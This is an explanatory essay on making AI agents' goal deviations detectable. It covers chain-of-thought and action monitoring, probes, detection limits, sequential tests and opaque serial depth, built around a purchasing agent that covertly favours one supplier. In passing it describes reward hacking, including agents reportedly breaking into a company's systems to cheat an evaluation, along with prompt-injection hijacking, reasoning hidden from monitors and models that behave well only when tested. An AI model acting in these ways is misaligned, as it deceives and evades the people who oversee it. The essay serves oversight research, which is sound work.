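# Designing AI agents so that departures from their goals leave observable traces

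## Agents, goal deviations and traces

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a browser, a code runner or a payment system. Firms give agents work that nobody watches step by step, so the people responsible need another way to learn whether an agent is doing what they told it to do. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it functions as intended, from its actions, its outputs and other available evidence. A monitor is a person, a program or a second model that examines this evidence and raises alarms. Monitorability depends partly on the model and partly on what its designers build around it.

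Suppose an agent pays a firm's suppliers. Its instructions are to collect quotes for each purchase, discard any that fail the specification or the delivery date, and pay the cheapest supplier left. But the agent favours one supplier, S, and never tells the firm. The firm needs 10,000 cartons by the first of the month. Supplier T quotes €8,700 but cannot deliver until the tenth. R quotes €9,400 and S quotes €9,900, and both can deliver in time. The agent should choose R under its instructions, but it pays S.

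### How an agent runs and how developers train it

A language model on its own only produces text. Software around the model turns the text into action by running a loop. The model receives a context, which holds its instructions and everything that has happened so far. It writes some reasoning, called its chain of thought (CoT), and then a tool call. A tool call is a short structured request, such as an order to send €9,900 to a given account. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, which the model uses for its next step.

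*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave an early formal statement of this loop. At step *t* the context is $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, where each *o* is an observation and each *a* an action, and the agent picks its next action with probability $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. *ReAct* changed the loop by treating a piece of reasoning, or thought, as another kind of action. A thought doesn't change the outside world or return an observation. It only lengthens the context, on which every later action depends. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a system for building personal agents, presents the same cycle and stresses that the cycle allows self-correction, because a result that contradicts the model's prediction feeds into the next thought.

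The arrangement is useful to an observer because it records thoughts and payments in order in the same file. But the thoughts can be wrong even when the outcome is right. Yao and colleagues hand-labelled 50 correct answers from their agent and 50 from a model that reasoned without looking anything up, using questions that required facts from several Wikipedia passages. Three of the agent's correct answers (6%) and seven of the other model's (14%) relied on invented facts or faulty reasoning.

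Developers train these models in two broad stages. In pretraining the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, credit this stage with the model's tendency to use its chain of thought much as people use ordinary language. Then comes reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes whatever earned a high score more likely. In the simplest version, the change to the model's weights θ after one attempt is

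$$\Delta\theta \propto (R-b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)$$

where *R* is the score and *b* a typical score for that task. If the attempt did better than usual, every step in it becomes more probable, including steps that contributed nothing.

The firm's instruction enters this formula only as part of the context. *R* drives the change, and it measures whatever the grader checked. Suppose the training tasks included mock purchases, and the grader checked only that the goods arrived and the invoice cleared. If S's mock invoices always cleared, picking S earned the reward whether or not S was cheapest, so training strengthened the habit of picking S.

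Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score in a way its trainers did not intend. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, describes a large example in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, looking for a way to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

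### What counts as a goal deviation

A goal deviation is behaviour that serves an aim other than the one the agent was given. "Aim" here means a pattern in what the agent does across situations, which does not require the agent to have wishes.

The payment to S on the carton order has several possible explanations. The agent may have misread R's price as €10,400, in which case it was still seeking the cheapest quote but made an error. An outsider may have hijacked it through prompt injection, for example by hiding a line in S's quote, in white text on a white page, that tells any AI reader to choose S. Korbak and colleagues give an example of what a hijacked agent may write in its reasoning: "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Or the purchasing manager may have told the agent to prefer S when prices are close, in which case it followed a bad instruction. If none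 of this happened and the agent steers orders to S anyway, it has deviated from its goal.

A firm can often separate these explanations by rerunning the order with one thing changed. It can correct the misread figure, remove the hidden line or delete the manager's sentence, and see whether S still wins. It should repeat each test several times, because a model's output varies from run to run. Comparing many orders also helps, since misread prices should benefit R and T about as often as S. A pattern favouring S isn't conclusive, though, because S may lay out its quotes in a way the model reads more accurately, and honest errors would then favour S too.

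A deviation can be open or hidden. The term "scheming" is narrower and covers cases where an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, as the technology news site The Decoder explains in its report on a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research. A deviation can also be minor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides malfunctions into reliability failures, such as fabricated information and flawed code, and loss of control, where systems operate outside anyone's control. An agent that occasionally overpays S by €500 does not fit neatly into either category, because its work is competent and the firm could switch it off at any moment if it had a reason to.

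### What an outsider can read

Nobody can simply look up an agent's goal, because whatever corresponds to one is spread across billions of numerical weights. Korbak and colleagues judge that interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model computes internally, needs further breakthroughs before it yields reliable tools for overseeing agents. Asking the agent produces more text from the same model, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists two ways such text can mislead: the reasoning may not reflect what drove the action, and reports may conceal failures. Agents are already in use, yet Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, state that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended. They cite recent incidents in which agents did not, including one during AISI's own testing. A firm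 that cannot verify its agent's goal can still observe the agent's actions and intervene, for example by stopping a payment.

A trace is any record that an outside observer can read and whose content differs statistically when the agent deviates from its goals. AISI's summary page *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four places to look for traces: the chain of thought, external actions, communication between agents, and internal activations (the numbers a model computes while producing its output). The full study behind that page, *Loss of Oversight* (2026) by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, also examines memory.

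Actions are the easiest traces to check. Every tool call passes through software that the firm can control, and a short script can compare each payment with the lowest adequate quote on file. In his summary of *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor describes action monitoring as a minimum safeguard, adequate where the harmful act is plainly incriminating. Favouring S may not be, because if the agent never asks R for a quote, S is the cheapest adequate supplier on file and the script finds nothing wrong. A person reading the log might notice the omission, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them.

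An agent's chain of thought can show why it took an action. Korbak and colleagues explain that when developers reward only the final result, they put no direct pressure on the reasoning, so it may reveal things that training would penalise in the answer, such as an intent to misbehave. In the tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors with access to the chain of thought did better than monitors with access only to actions.

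Reading an agent's chain of thought takes computing time, because another model usually does the reading. The Substack writer miclchen reports in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* that in March 2026 OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking at maximum effort to review its internal coding agents' full sessions within 30 minutes of each session's end. That delay may be tolerable for code, but a payment could have cleared by then. The chain of thought can also omit the decisive step, because a model can do some of its reasoning in its activations and write only harmless text, especially on tasks too easy to require written reasoning. Comparing three quotes is probably such a task. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue, and a payment to a legitimate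 supplier comes close to that situation.

Larger systems divide the work among agents, so that one might collect quotes while another vets suppliers. Today these agents exchange messages in text, which a monitor can read as easily as any other text. Piecing the messages together takes more work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that planning and deliberation are spread over many contexts and handoffs, so no single log holds the whole chain of reasoning. A monitor that reads one log at a time will miss a bias that shows only when the logs are read together.

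Many agents also keep notes from one session to the next. These files are short and quick to read, but someone has to check them against the facts, and they contain only what the agent wrote down. Taylor warns that future systems may leave no notes to read, because they may store memories as lists of numbers instead of text or keep updating the model's own weights.

Reading internal activations requires access to the model itself, which a firm that rents a model over the internet normally lacks. Researchers commonly read activations with a probe, a small classifier fitted to activations from labelled examples. A fitted probe takes little compute to run and can work before the agent acts, whereas logs would reveal a wrong tool call only afterwards. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) proposes an agent whose probes estimate, before each tool call, whether the task needs a tool and how risky the call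 would be. The software then allows the call, sends it for review or blocks it.

A probe may miss whatever its labelled examples did not cover. Goodfire has built probes for reward hacking, but the deployed systems discussed in *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) detect misuse by people, not agents pursuing their own aims. By October 2026 OpenAI was combining probes with other methods. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as the bottom layer, followed by a model-based reviewer, investigating agents and then a human response. This order presumably reserves the checks that need more compute for cases flagged by those that need less.

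*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a chain from a model's computation to its reasoning text, then to its action and then to the monitor, in which each link has its own limits. The favour to S could show up at any link or at none, and where it does, the same content usually has an innocent explanation.

| Record | What it might hold if the agent favours S | An innocent explanation |
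|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | A search for grounds to exclude R, before any fault in R's quote has come up | The agent double-checks every low quote |
| Actions | S wins nearly every order on which its price was within 10% of the lowest | S answers faster, so more of its quotes arrive in time |
| Messages between agents | A request to check R's certificates, and no such request for S | R's certificates were about to expire |
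| Stored memory | A note that R delivers late, with no late delivery in the firm's books | A warehouse clerk reported the delay by phone |
| Internal activations | A probe for rigged choices scores high just before the payment to S | The probe responds to large sums, and S handles the large orders |

### Altered records and false alarms

All of this assumes that the record still holds what the agent wrote at the time. An agent that can edit its own memory file could delete the note about R after using it. Protection against this usually starts with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, changing one digit gives a completely different string, and if the hash function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string. Someone who wrote down Monday's string can therefore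 check on Friday whether the file has changed, without having kept a copy of it.

Even with an intact record, the monitor must decide when to raise an alarm, and two rates measure how well it does so. The true positive rate is the share of deviations that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of proper actions that do. Both matter because deviations are usually rare. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 payments a year and 20 of them wrongly favour S. A monitor with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% catches 18 of the 20 but also flags about 100 proper payments, so about one alarm in seven is real.

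The record itself sets a ceiling on what any monitor can achieve. If *r* runs over everything the record might contain, then

$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_r \bigl|\,P(r \mid \text{deviation}) - P(r \mid \text{proper conduct})\,\bigr|$$

If the record looks the same whether or not the agent departs from its goal, the right-hand side is zero, and even the best monitor does no better than a random alarm. Designers can raise this limit on detection by changing what the agent must record, whereas a better monitor only gets closer to it.

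The number of false alarms a firm can tolerate depends on what happens after each alarm. Korbak and colleagues observe that even a monitor with a high false positive rate can be useful when the model can easily try again. An agent can redo a comparison of three quotes with little effort, but a firm that froze a hundred legitimate payments a year would soon lose some suppliers.

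## Stating the deviation so that some record could reveal it

A designer who wants a deviation to be noticeable has to describe it as something that can be counted, and then ask whether any record the firm keeps would look different if the agent behaved that way. "The agent favours S" is too vague to check, but anyone with the purchasing records can count purchases to test whether the agent picks S more than half the time when S and R quote the same price and both meet the specification.

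### The limit on any detector

The ceiling on a monitor's true positive rate minus its false positive rate has a name. It is the total variation distance between the records of a deviating agent and those of a compliant one. *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* (2024), which concerns hidden marks in machine-written text, defines this distance as the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

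$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A \,|Q(A) - P(A)|$$

*P* is the distribution of records from a compliant agent, and *Q* is the distribution from a deviating one. A detector raises an alarm on some set *A* of possible records. Its true positive rate is *Q(A)* and its false positive rate is *P(A)*, so the difference between them cannot exceed the largest value of *Q(S)* − *P(S)* over all sets *S* of records. A detector reaches this limit if it raises an alarm exactly when the record is more probable under *Q* than under *P*.

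*The Oversight Gap* (2026) applies the limit to language models that act as monitors. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of deviations a monitor catches and the share of proper runs it lets through. This can be at most ½ + TV/2, where TV is the total variation distance. A monitor that scores below this maximum is missing usable signal, but no monitor can avoid the error that remains at the maximum. Separating the two kinds of error requires knowing TV. A firm can calculate it for simple choices between suppliers, but nobody can list every possible chain of thought with its probability, so researchers estimate other quantities, such as the mutual information between reasoning and output.

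### Favouritism among tied quotes

Suppose S and R quote the same price and both can deliver. A fair agent picks S half the time, and a biased one picks S 60% of the time. For a single tie the total variation distance is

$$\tfrac12\bigl(|0.6-0.5| + |0.4-0.5|\bigr) = 0.1$$

A monitor's best strategy is to flag every tie that S wins. This flags the biased agent 60% of the time and the fair agent 50%, for a balanced accuracy of 55%.

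More ties make a biased agent easier to distinguish from a fair one. Over 100 ties, the best rule is to raise an alarm if S wins 56 or more, which catches a biased agent about 82% of the time and flags a fair one about 14% of the time. A firm would rather not wait for a fixed number of ties, but if it reruns an ordinary statistical test after each one, every rerun adds another chance of a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of systems that use one model to grade another, found that a standard test with a nominal 5% error rate, repeated after every observation, raised false alarms on 67% of unchanged data streams in one dataset and 75% in another.

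A sequential test avoids this. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. Each time S wins a tie, it multiplies the score by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each time R wins, by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. It raises an alarm if the score ever reaches 20. With a fair agent the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's stake in a fair game, and a gambler who starts with €1 can reach €20 at most one time in twenty. The false alarm rate therefore stays at or below 5% however long the monitor runs. (A firm would choose that 5% according to what a false alarm costs it.)

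How long the test takes depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how fast evidence accumulates:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,P) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

The KL divergence is the average rise in the logarithm of the score per observation when the agent is biased. For the tied quotes it is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or about 0.0201. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves that if a test has a false alarm rate of at most α and is certain to catch the deviation eventually, it needs at least ln(1/α)/KL observations on average. With α = 0.05, that is ln 20 divided by 0.0201, or about 149 ties. The test just described comes close to this minimum, averaging between 149 and 158 ties, because its score can overshoot 20 by a factor of at most 1.2.

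Small biases are much harder to find. If the agent picks S 70% of the time, the minimum falls to 36 ties, and if it picks S 55% of the time, the minimum rises to about 600. The designer also has to decide what size of bias to look for. A test built to find a 60% preference may never raise an alarm on an agent with a 55% preference, because that agent's score tends to drift very slightly downwards. A test built for 55% catches the 60% agent, but takes about 200 ties.

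The same kind of test works on records that contain more than a list of winners. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a method by Sadhuka and colleagues in which a second model estimates, after each step of an agent's run, how likely the run is to succeed. The monitor divides the probability of seeing those estimates in a failed run by the probability of seeing them in a successful one, and raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/α. Calculating these probabilities requires earlier examples of both kinds of run.

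### What a fair agent would do

The calculation assumed that a fair agent picks S half the time. Real agents have habits that break this assumption even when they prefer neither supplier. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where agents choose between businesses, the first proposal to arrive won between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model, and the third almost never won. If S's sales desk answers faster than R's, S will win most ties.

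Telling the agent to ignore the order of the quotes is not a reliable fix. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that an instruction to ignore position made no significant difference to shopping agents. It also found that one model switched from favouring the bottom row of products to favouring the top row after an update. A firm would do better to shuffle the quotes in software before the agent sees them, and to measure the baseline again whenever the model changes.

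In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and academic papers, and carefully compared items from different websites that met the same requirements. A judge model checked the requirements without seeing where an item came from. To remove the effect of order, the researchers showed each list in every rotation, so that each item appeared once in each position. Of the 144 pairings of a model with one of the four most common websites in each domain, 110 showed a significant preference or aversion. The median preferred site had an advantage of 15 percentage points over an average site, and the median avoided site had a disadvantage of 18. The biased purchasing agent's 20-point preference for S over R is similar in size, so the example is plausible.

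These preferences also affected choices between items that were not tied. When an item from a preferred site met one fewer requirement than an item from an avoided site, and the agent chose only one of them, it chose the worse item 68% of the time at the median. When the worse item came from the avoided site instead, the agent chose it 2% of the time.

Song and colleagues then kept the items' text fixed and changed only the source labels. Every model, in every domain, chose the same items more often under a preferred label. A firm can run a similar test by swapping the names on two quotes. S's advantage will stay with its layout if that layout is merely easier to read, but will move to the other quote if the agent is responding to the name. The swap doesn't show why the name matters. The experiments suggest that models sometimes use a source's reputation to fill in missing details, which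 is closer to an honest mistake than to a separate aim.

### Faults that must show within a fixed delay

In the 1990s, engineers faced a similar problem in heating plants and car engines, where they had to use other readings to infer the failure of parts that no sensor could observe. They modelled these machines as discrete-event systems, which move from state to state through a series of events, only some of which an observer can see. Sampath and others defined diagnosability for such systems in 1995. *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018) explains that a fault is diagnosable if an observer can detect every occurrence with certainty within a bounded number of events.

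A fault is diagnosable if there is a number *n* such that, once *n* events have followed the fault, every possible run with the same visible events also contains the fault. One of the original examples was a heating system with a valve that could stick and only two instruments, a flow sensor and a pump pressure sensor. To test such a design, engineers run two copies of the model side by side, with the fault in only one, and require both to produce the same visible events. If the pair can continue like this forever, the fault is not diagnosable. The running time of this check grows only polynomially with the size of the model, so it is practical for fairly large systems.

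*Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, illustrates the idea with four tiny systems that translate easily into purchasing. Suppose the fault is that the agent doesn't ask R for a quote. If the firm records only payments, and these are the same with or without the request, the fault never shows. If software compares the quote requests with the supplier list at the end of each month, the fault shows within a month. If an auditor makes the comparison at some unspecified date, the fault shows eventually, but nobody can say how much the agent will have bought by then, and the 1995 definition rules this design out. If the log has a line for every supplier on every order, which the software fills in when a request goes out, a skipped request leaves a blank at once. The blank reveals an omission, which a log of the agent's actions could not record.

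Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis (1998), in *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems*, complained that engineers often designed the controller and the diagnostic system separately, which could leave faults undiagnosable, and they proposed designing the two together. The advice carries over to agents better than the mathematics does. The check needs a complete model of what the system can do, which nobody has for a language model. It also requires certainty, which the tied quotes never provide. A fair agent picks S ten times running about once in 1,024 attempts, so no series of choices proves bias, even though a few hundred ties would make a 60% preference fairly plain. *The Oversight Gap* warns that the lack of a conclusive record doesn't mean that the records of good and bad agents have the same distribution. Later engineers added probabilities to the models of discrete-event systems,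 which brings them closer to the statistical tests above.

### Instructions that a finite record can refute

How the firm words its instruction also determines what a log can establish. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) found that a monitor that only watches a program's steps and stops the program before it breaks a rule can enforce only safety properties. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. Any violation becomes definite at a particular step, and nothing afterward can undo it. Paying S €9,900 while an adequate quote of €9,400 is on file is such a violation.

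A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. No unfinished record can show that it has been violated, because the good thing may still happen. Schneider gives the example of a rule that no user may be denied a resource forever. Adding a maximum waiting time turns this rule into a safety property, and a monitor can then detect a violation. A purchasing firm can do the same by setting deadlines. The table applies these distinctions, together with Bollig's classification of what a finite record can settle, to some possible instructions.

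| Instruction to the agent | Can a log refute it? | Can a log confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never pay more than the lowest adequate quote on file | Yes, at the first overpayment | No, since the agent may still overpay later |
| Ask R for a quote at some point | No | Yes, at the first request |
| Never permanently stop asking R for quotes | No | No |
| Ask R for a quote at least every 30 days | Yes, on day 31 | No, since a later gap is always possible |

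The rule "Do not let a supplier's name affect the choice" fits none of these rows. Schneider points out that whether one value influences another in a given run depends partly on what would have happened in other runs, so a monitor that judges each run alone cannot enforce such a rule exactly. An agent that ignores S's name entirely could still buy from S. To check the rule, the firm has to compare runs, for example by swapping the suppliers' names.

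### Why goals are harder to establish than actions

A log can show that the agent paid S, but many different goals would have led to the same payment. The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described the full set of reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal and found that the set is usually large. It even includes a reward of zero for everything, under which all behaviour is equally good. Better data of the same kind does not remove the difficulty, because the reward can remain ambiguous even when an observer knows the optimal behaviour perfectly (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021).

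Suppose S was the cheapest adequate supplier for every order last year. Then "buy the cheapest", "buy from S" and "buy from S unless it costs over 10% more" would have produced identical records, and the total variation distance between them would be zero. The carton order, with R at €9,400 and S at €9,900, distinguishes the first goal from the other two. An order with R at €8,500 and S at €9,900 would distinguish those two from each other. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent chooses somewhat randomly but favours better options, its behaviour in sufficiently different environments identifies its reward, up to a constant. The firm can therefore learn more about the agent's goal from a year of varied orders than from several years of similar ones.

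Their proof assumes that the agent pursues the same reward in every environment. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, instead considers agents whose behaviour depends on signs that someone is testing them. Under any finite set of tests, an agent that always complies and one that complies only when tested can produce the same results. Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently otherwise. This shows that ordinary training can produce such a model, but not how often one arises by accident. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems grow more capable, since behaving well can also serve a bad goal. Inspecting the model itself also has limits.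 Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who trains certain kinds of model can plant a change that no efficient inspection will find.

A designer can build a monitor for a particular thing a wrong goal would lead the agent to do, but not for "the wrong goal" in general.

### From a deviation to a record

For each deviation that matters, the designer can work through four steps. The favouritism among ties shows how they fit together.

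1. **Name the deviation.** When S and R tie, the agent picks S 60% of the time instead of 50%.
2. **Name the record it would change.** The firm keeps a payment log with the payee and the amount. Favouring S would raise S's share of the payments.
3. **Estimate the size of the change.** Suppose the firm makes 10,000 payments a year, S normally receives 30% of them, and 2% of orders end in a tie between S and R. The bias lifts S's share from 30% to 30.2%. The KL divergence is then about 0.0000095 per payment, and a test with a 5% false alarm rate would need about 315,000 payments on average, or 31 years. It would also need to know S's fair share almost exactly.
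4. **Add a record if no existing one changes enough.** If the firm also stores every quote, it can pick out the 200 or so ties each year and ignore the other payments. The 150 ties that the test needs then arrive in about nine months.

The firm could shorten the wait by giving the agent each tied pair several times with the names swapped, provided the agent treats these repeats like real orders. But if the agent doesn't ask R for a price, no tie occurs, and the stored quotes can't show that one was missed. Detecting that deviation takes a separate record, such as the log with a line for every supplier on every order.

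## Choosing a model that has to reason in readable text

A firm can build its own log of quote requests, but it gets a chain of thought only if the model writes one. How much a model has to write depends partly on its architecture (how its computations are arranged), because some architectures allow long reasoning that never becomes text. Two agents could therefore make the same payments even though only one left pages of written reasoning.

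### Why a transformer has to write things down

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, usually several dozen. At each layer, the list for one token can take in information from the lists for earlier tokens. The top layer produces a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and feeds it into the bottom of the stack for the next round.

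Information therefore moves only up through the layers and forward along the text, so a result from the top layer can reach a lower layer only after the model has turned it into a token. With a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, one token carries at most about 17 bits, while a list of 2,048 16-bit numbers holds nearly 33,000 bits.

Korbak and colleagues build an argument on this structure:

1. In a transformer, results from late layers get back to early layers only through tokens.
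2. Hard tasks need a long series of steps, each depending on the one before, and a single pass through the layers has room for only so many.
3. A model that carries out a hard plan must therefore put some of its working into tokens, normally in its chain of thought.

The second premise concerns serial work, and a large task is not always serial. A computer can add up 1,024 invoices in ten rounds by adding pairs in parallel, then adding pairs of the sums, and so on. Planning is usually more serial, because the best second move depends on the result of the first. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that, under widely believed conjectures, a standard planning problem cannot be solved in a small number of serial steps, even with a great many calculations running in parallel.

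People must also be able to understand what the model writes. A model could in principle give its tokens private meanings, so the argument relies on models using words in the ordinary way they learned in pretraining. Korbak and colleagues call the combination of these two points the externalized reasoning property: on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand it. The need for working memory follows from the architecture, but readability depends on training, which can change.

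Models also write down reasoning they could do silently. An agent can see that R's €9,400 is less than S's €9,900 without writing anything, yet it may still write that it needs a reason to rule R out. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity of reasoning aloud from the propensity to do so. A monitor can catch misbehaviour that a model reveals only through propensity, but a clean record is then weak evidence of good behaviour, because the tendency can fade with training or when the model learns that someone is reading its reasoning. The researchers could not tell how much of the success of monitoring up to 2025 came from each.

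### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, turned "room for only so many steps" into a number. They could have counted layers, but designers disagree about what a layer is, and some layers do more than others. They borrowed a measure from complexity theory instead. A circuit breaks a computation down into simple operations, each of which combines two numbers (by adding or multiplying them, for example) or applies a simple function to one. The depth of the circuit is the number of operations on its longest path from input to output. Many circuits compute the same function, so the depth of a network *f* is that of the shallowest one:

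$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\;\max_{P \in C}\;\text{length}(P)$$

*C* ranges over the circuits that compute *f*, and *P* ranges over the paths through each circuit. The size of *C* may grow only polynomially with the number of weights in the model, which rules out a huge table that stores every answer in advance.

Opaque serial depth is the depth of the longest computation between points that a person can read, such as written tokens.

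The worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit replaces a negative result with zero before passing it on.

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and removes negatives (1 step), which makes 2.
- The second multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds them in pairs (2 steps) and removes negatives (1 step), which makes 4.
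- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds them in pairs (2 steps), which makes 3.

The total is 9. If a person could read the numbers that leave the first hidden layer, the longest unread stretch would fall to 4 + 3 = 7. If the network runs 100 times, with each output becoming the next input, the whole computation is 900 steps deep. Its opaque serial depth is still 9 if people can read every output, and 900 if they can't. A chain of thought likewise lets a model do a lot of serial work in short unread stretches.

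Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a full-sized model, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds of 4,490 for the version with 1 billion weights, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. The largest model has 27 times as many weights as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Text length also has little effect on the bound, which for the smallest model is 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds 8 steps.

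They also released a program that calculates a bound from a model's code in seconds, though its bounds are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand. For a mixture-of-experts model, in which only some parts of the network process each token, it gave 4,096, compared with 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They concluded that mixtures of experts probably have lower depth, but the one they tested had only 28 layers, and they used a text of 512 tokens. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) applied the same program to the newer Gemma 4 family and got 21,235 for the mixture of experts and 13,750 for a larger ordinary model. These are upper bounds, so the true order could differ, but anyone comparing two models should calculate their depths rather than rely on the type of architecture.

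### How depth grows in other architectures

The differences between architectures are far larger than those within the Gemma family. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *D* the length of the list of numbers for each token, *T* the number of tokens and *K* the number of unwritten reasoning steps. The growth rates come from Brown-Cohen and colleagues. The last column applies them to a model with 50 layers, lists of 4,096 numbers, 16,384 tokens and 1,000 unwritten steps. It leaves out constant factors, so only the rough ratios between rows are meaningful.

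| Architecture | What passes on unread | Growth of opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Nothing beyond a single pass through the layers | *L*(log *T* + log *D*) | 1,300 |
| Recurrent network | A running summary, handed from each token to the next | (*L* + *T*) log *D* | 197,000 |
| Continuous latent reasoning | The top layer's numbers, fed straight back into the first layer | *LK*(log *T* + log *D*) | 1,300,000 |
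| Persistent unreadable memory | Stored numbers that later sessions read and rewrite | No limit in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* | No limit |

The longest chain of computation an ordinary transformer can do without writing any of it down grows only logarithmically with the length of the text. In a recurrent network it can grow linearly, because the network can process its summary of the text a little further at every token. In continuous latent reasoning, the model doesn't pick a token after each step, so 1,000 steps of reasoning form one unbroken computation.

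Unreadable memory matters most for an agent that works for months. If the purchasing agent keeps its notes as text, the count starts again whenever it writes a note, and the firm can read the notes. If it stores lists of numbers instead, each order can build on results from the previous order that the firm can't read. Over a year, the agent could gradually refine a way of steering work to S without any readable step.

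All of these figures depend on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that no clean definition exists and suggest two kinds of evidence. One is whether people, or models standing in for them, can answer questions about the reasoning from the marked points alone. The other is whether training tied those points to human language and then applied little pressure to move away from it.

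### A version that can be settled before training

Redwood Research, an organisation that works on AI safety, built a stricter definition on the second kind of evidence. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count a point in the computation as readable only if it is a "natural-language-rooted node". Such a node has to meet three conditions:

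- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material at that point by imitating it. Code and images count as well as prose.
- The model can output only tokens whose meanings come from that early training. This excludes lists of numbers, blends of several tokens and newly invented symbols.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat those tokens as another kind of data. A developer could otherwise train a model to encode its internal numbers as ordinary-looking text and call the result readable.

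A fourth condition follows from the other three but is stated for clarity. Training must not backpropagate gradients through the tokens as if they were continuous values, because this would shape the tokens to be useful to the next layer rather than meaningful to a person.

NLS depth is the longest path between such nodes. A developer can work it out before training starts, because it depends only on the architecture, the training recipe and the way the model will run. Monitorability tests need a finished model, so a developer can run them only after paying for the training, and someone has to choose which tasks to test.

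By design, most later training does not affect NLS depth. Reinforcement learning, penalties for long reasoning and direct training on the chain of thought all leave it unchanged, even if they make the text illegible. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want to distinguish today's models from architectures that could reason at length without text, and because they suspect that garbled reasoning will be easier to repair in models with low NLS depth. They recommend reporting NLS depth alongside measurements of monitorability.

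For a standard transformer they give an approximate formula, where *d* is the length of the list for each token and *S* is the length of the text:

$$\text{NLS depth} \approx L\,\bigl(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\bigr)$$

A model with 60 layers, lists of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. A text eight times as long raises this to 5,340. Running the whole stack three times before each token would triple the original depth to 15,480, and 1,000 steps of continuous latent reasoning would raise it to more than five million.

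Among open models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000, and depth had grown slowly over recent years. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored high because some of its small calculations happen to be very serial, which they regard as a flaw in their definition. Some recurrent designs also fare better on this measure than in the table above. Mamba, for example, passes a hidden summary from token to token, but the same result can be computed largely in parallel, so its depth is only moderately higher than a transformer's.

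### DiffusionGemma, a case between the extremes

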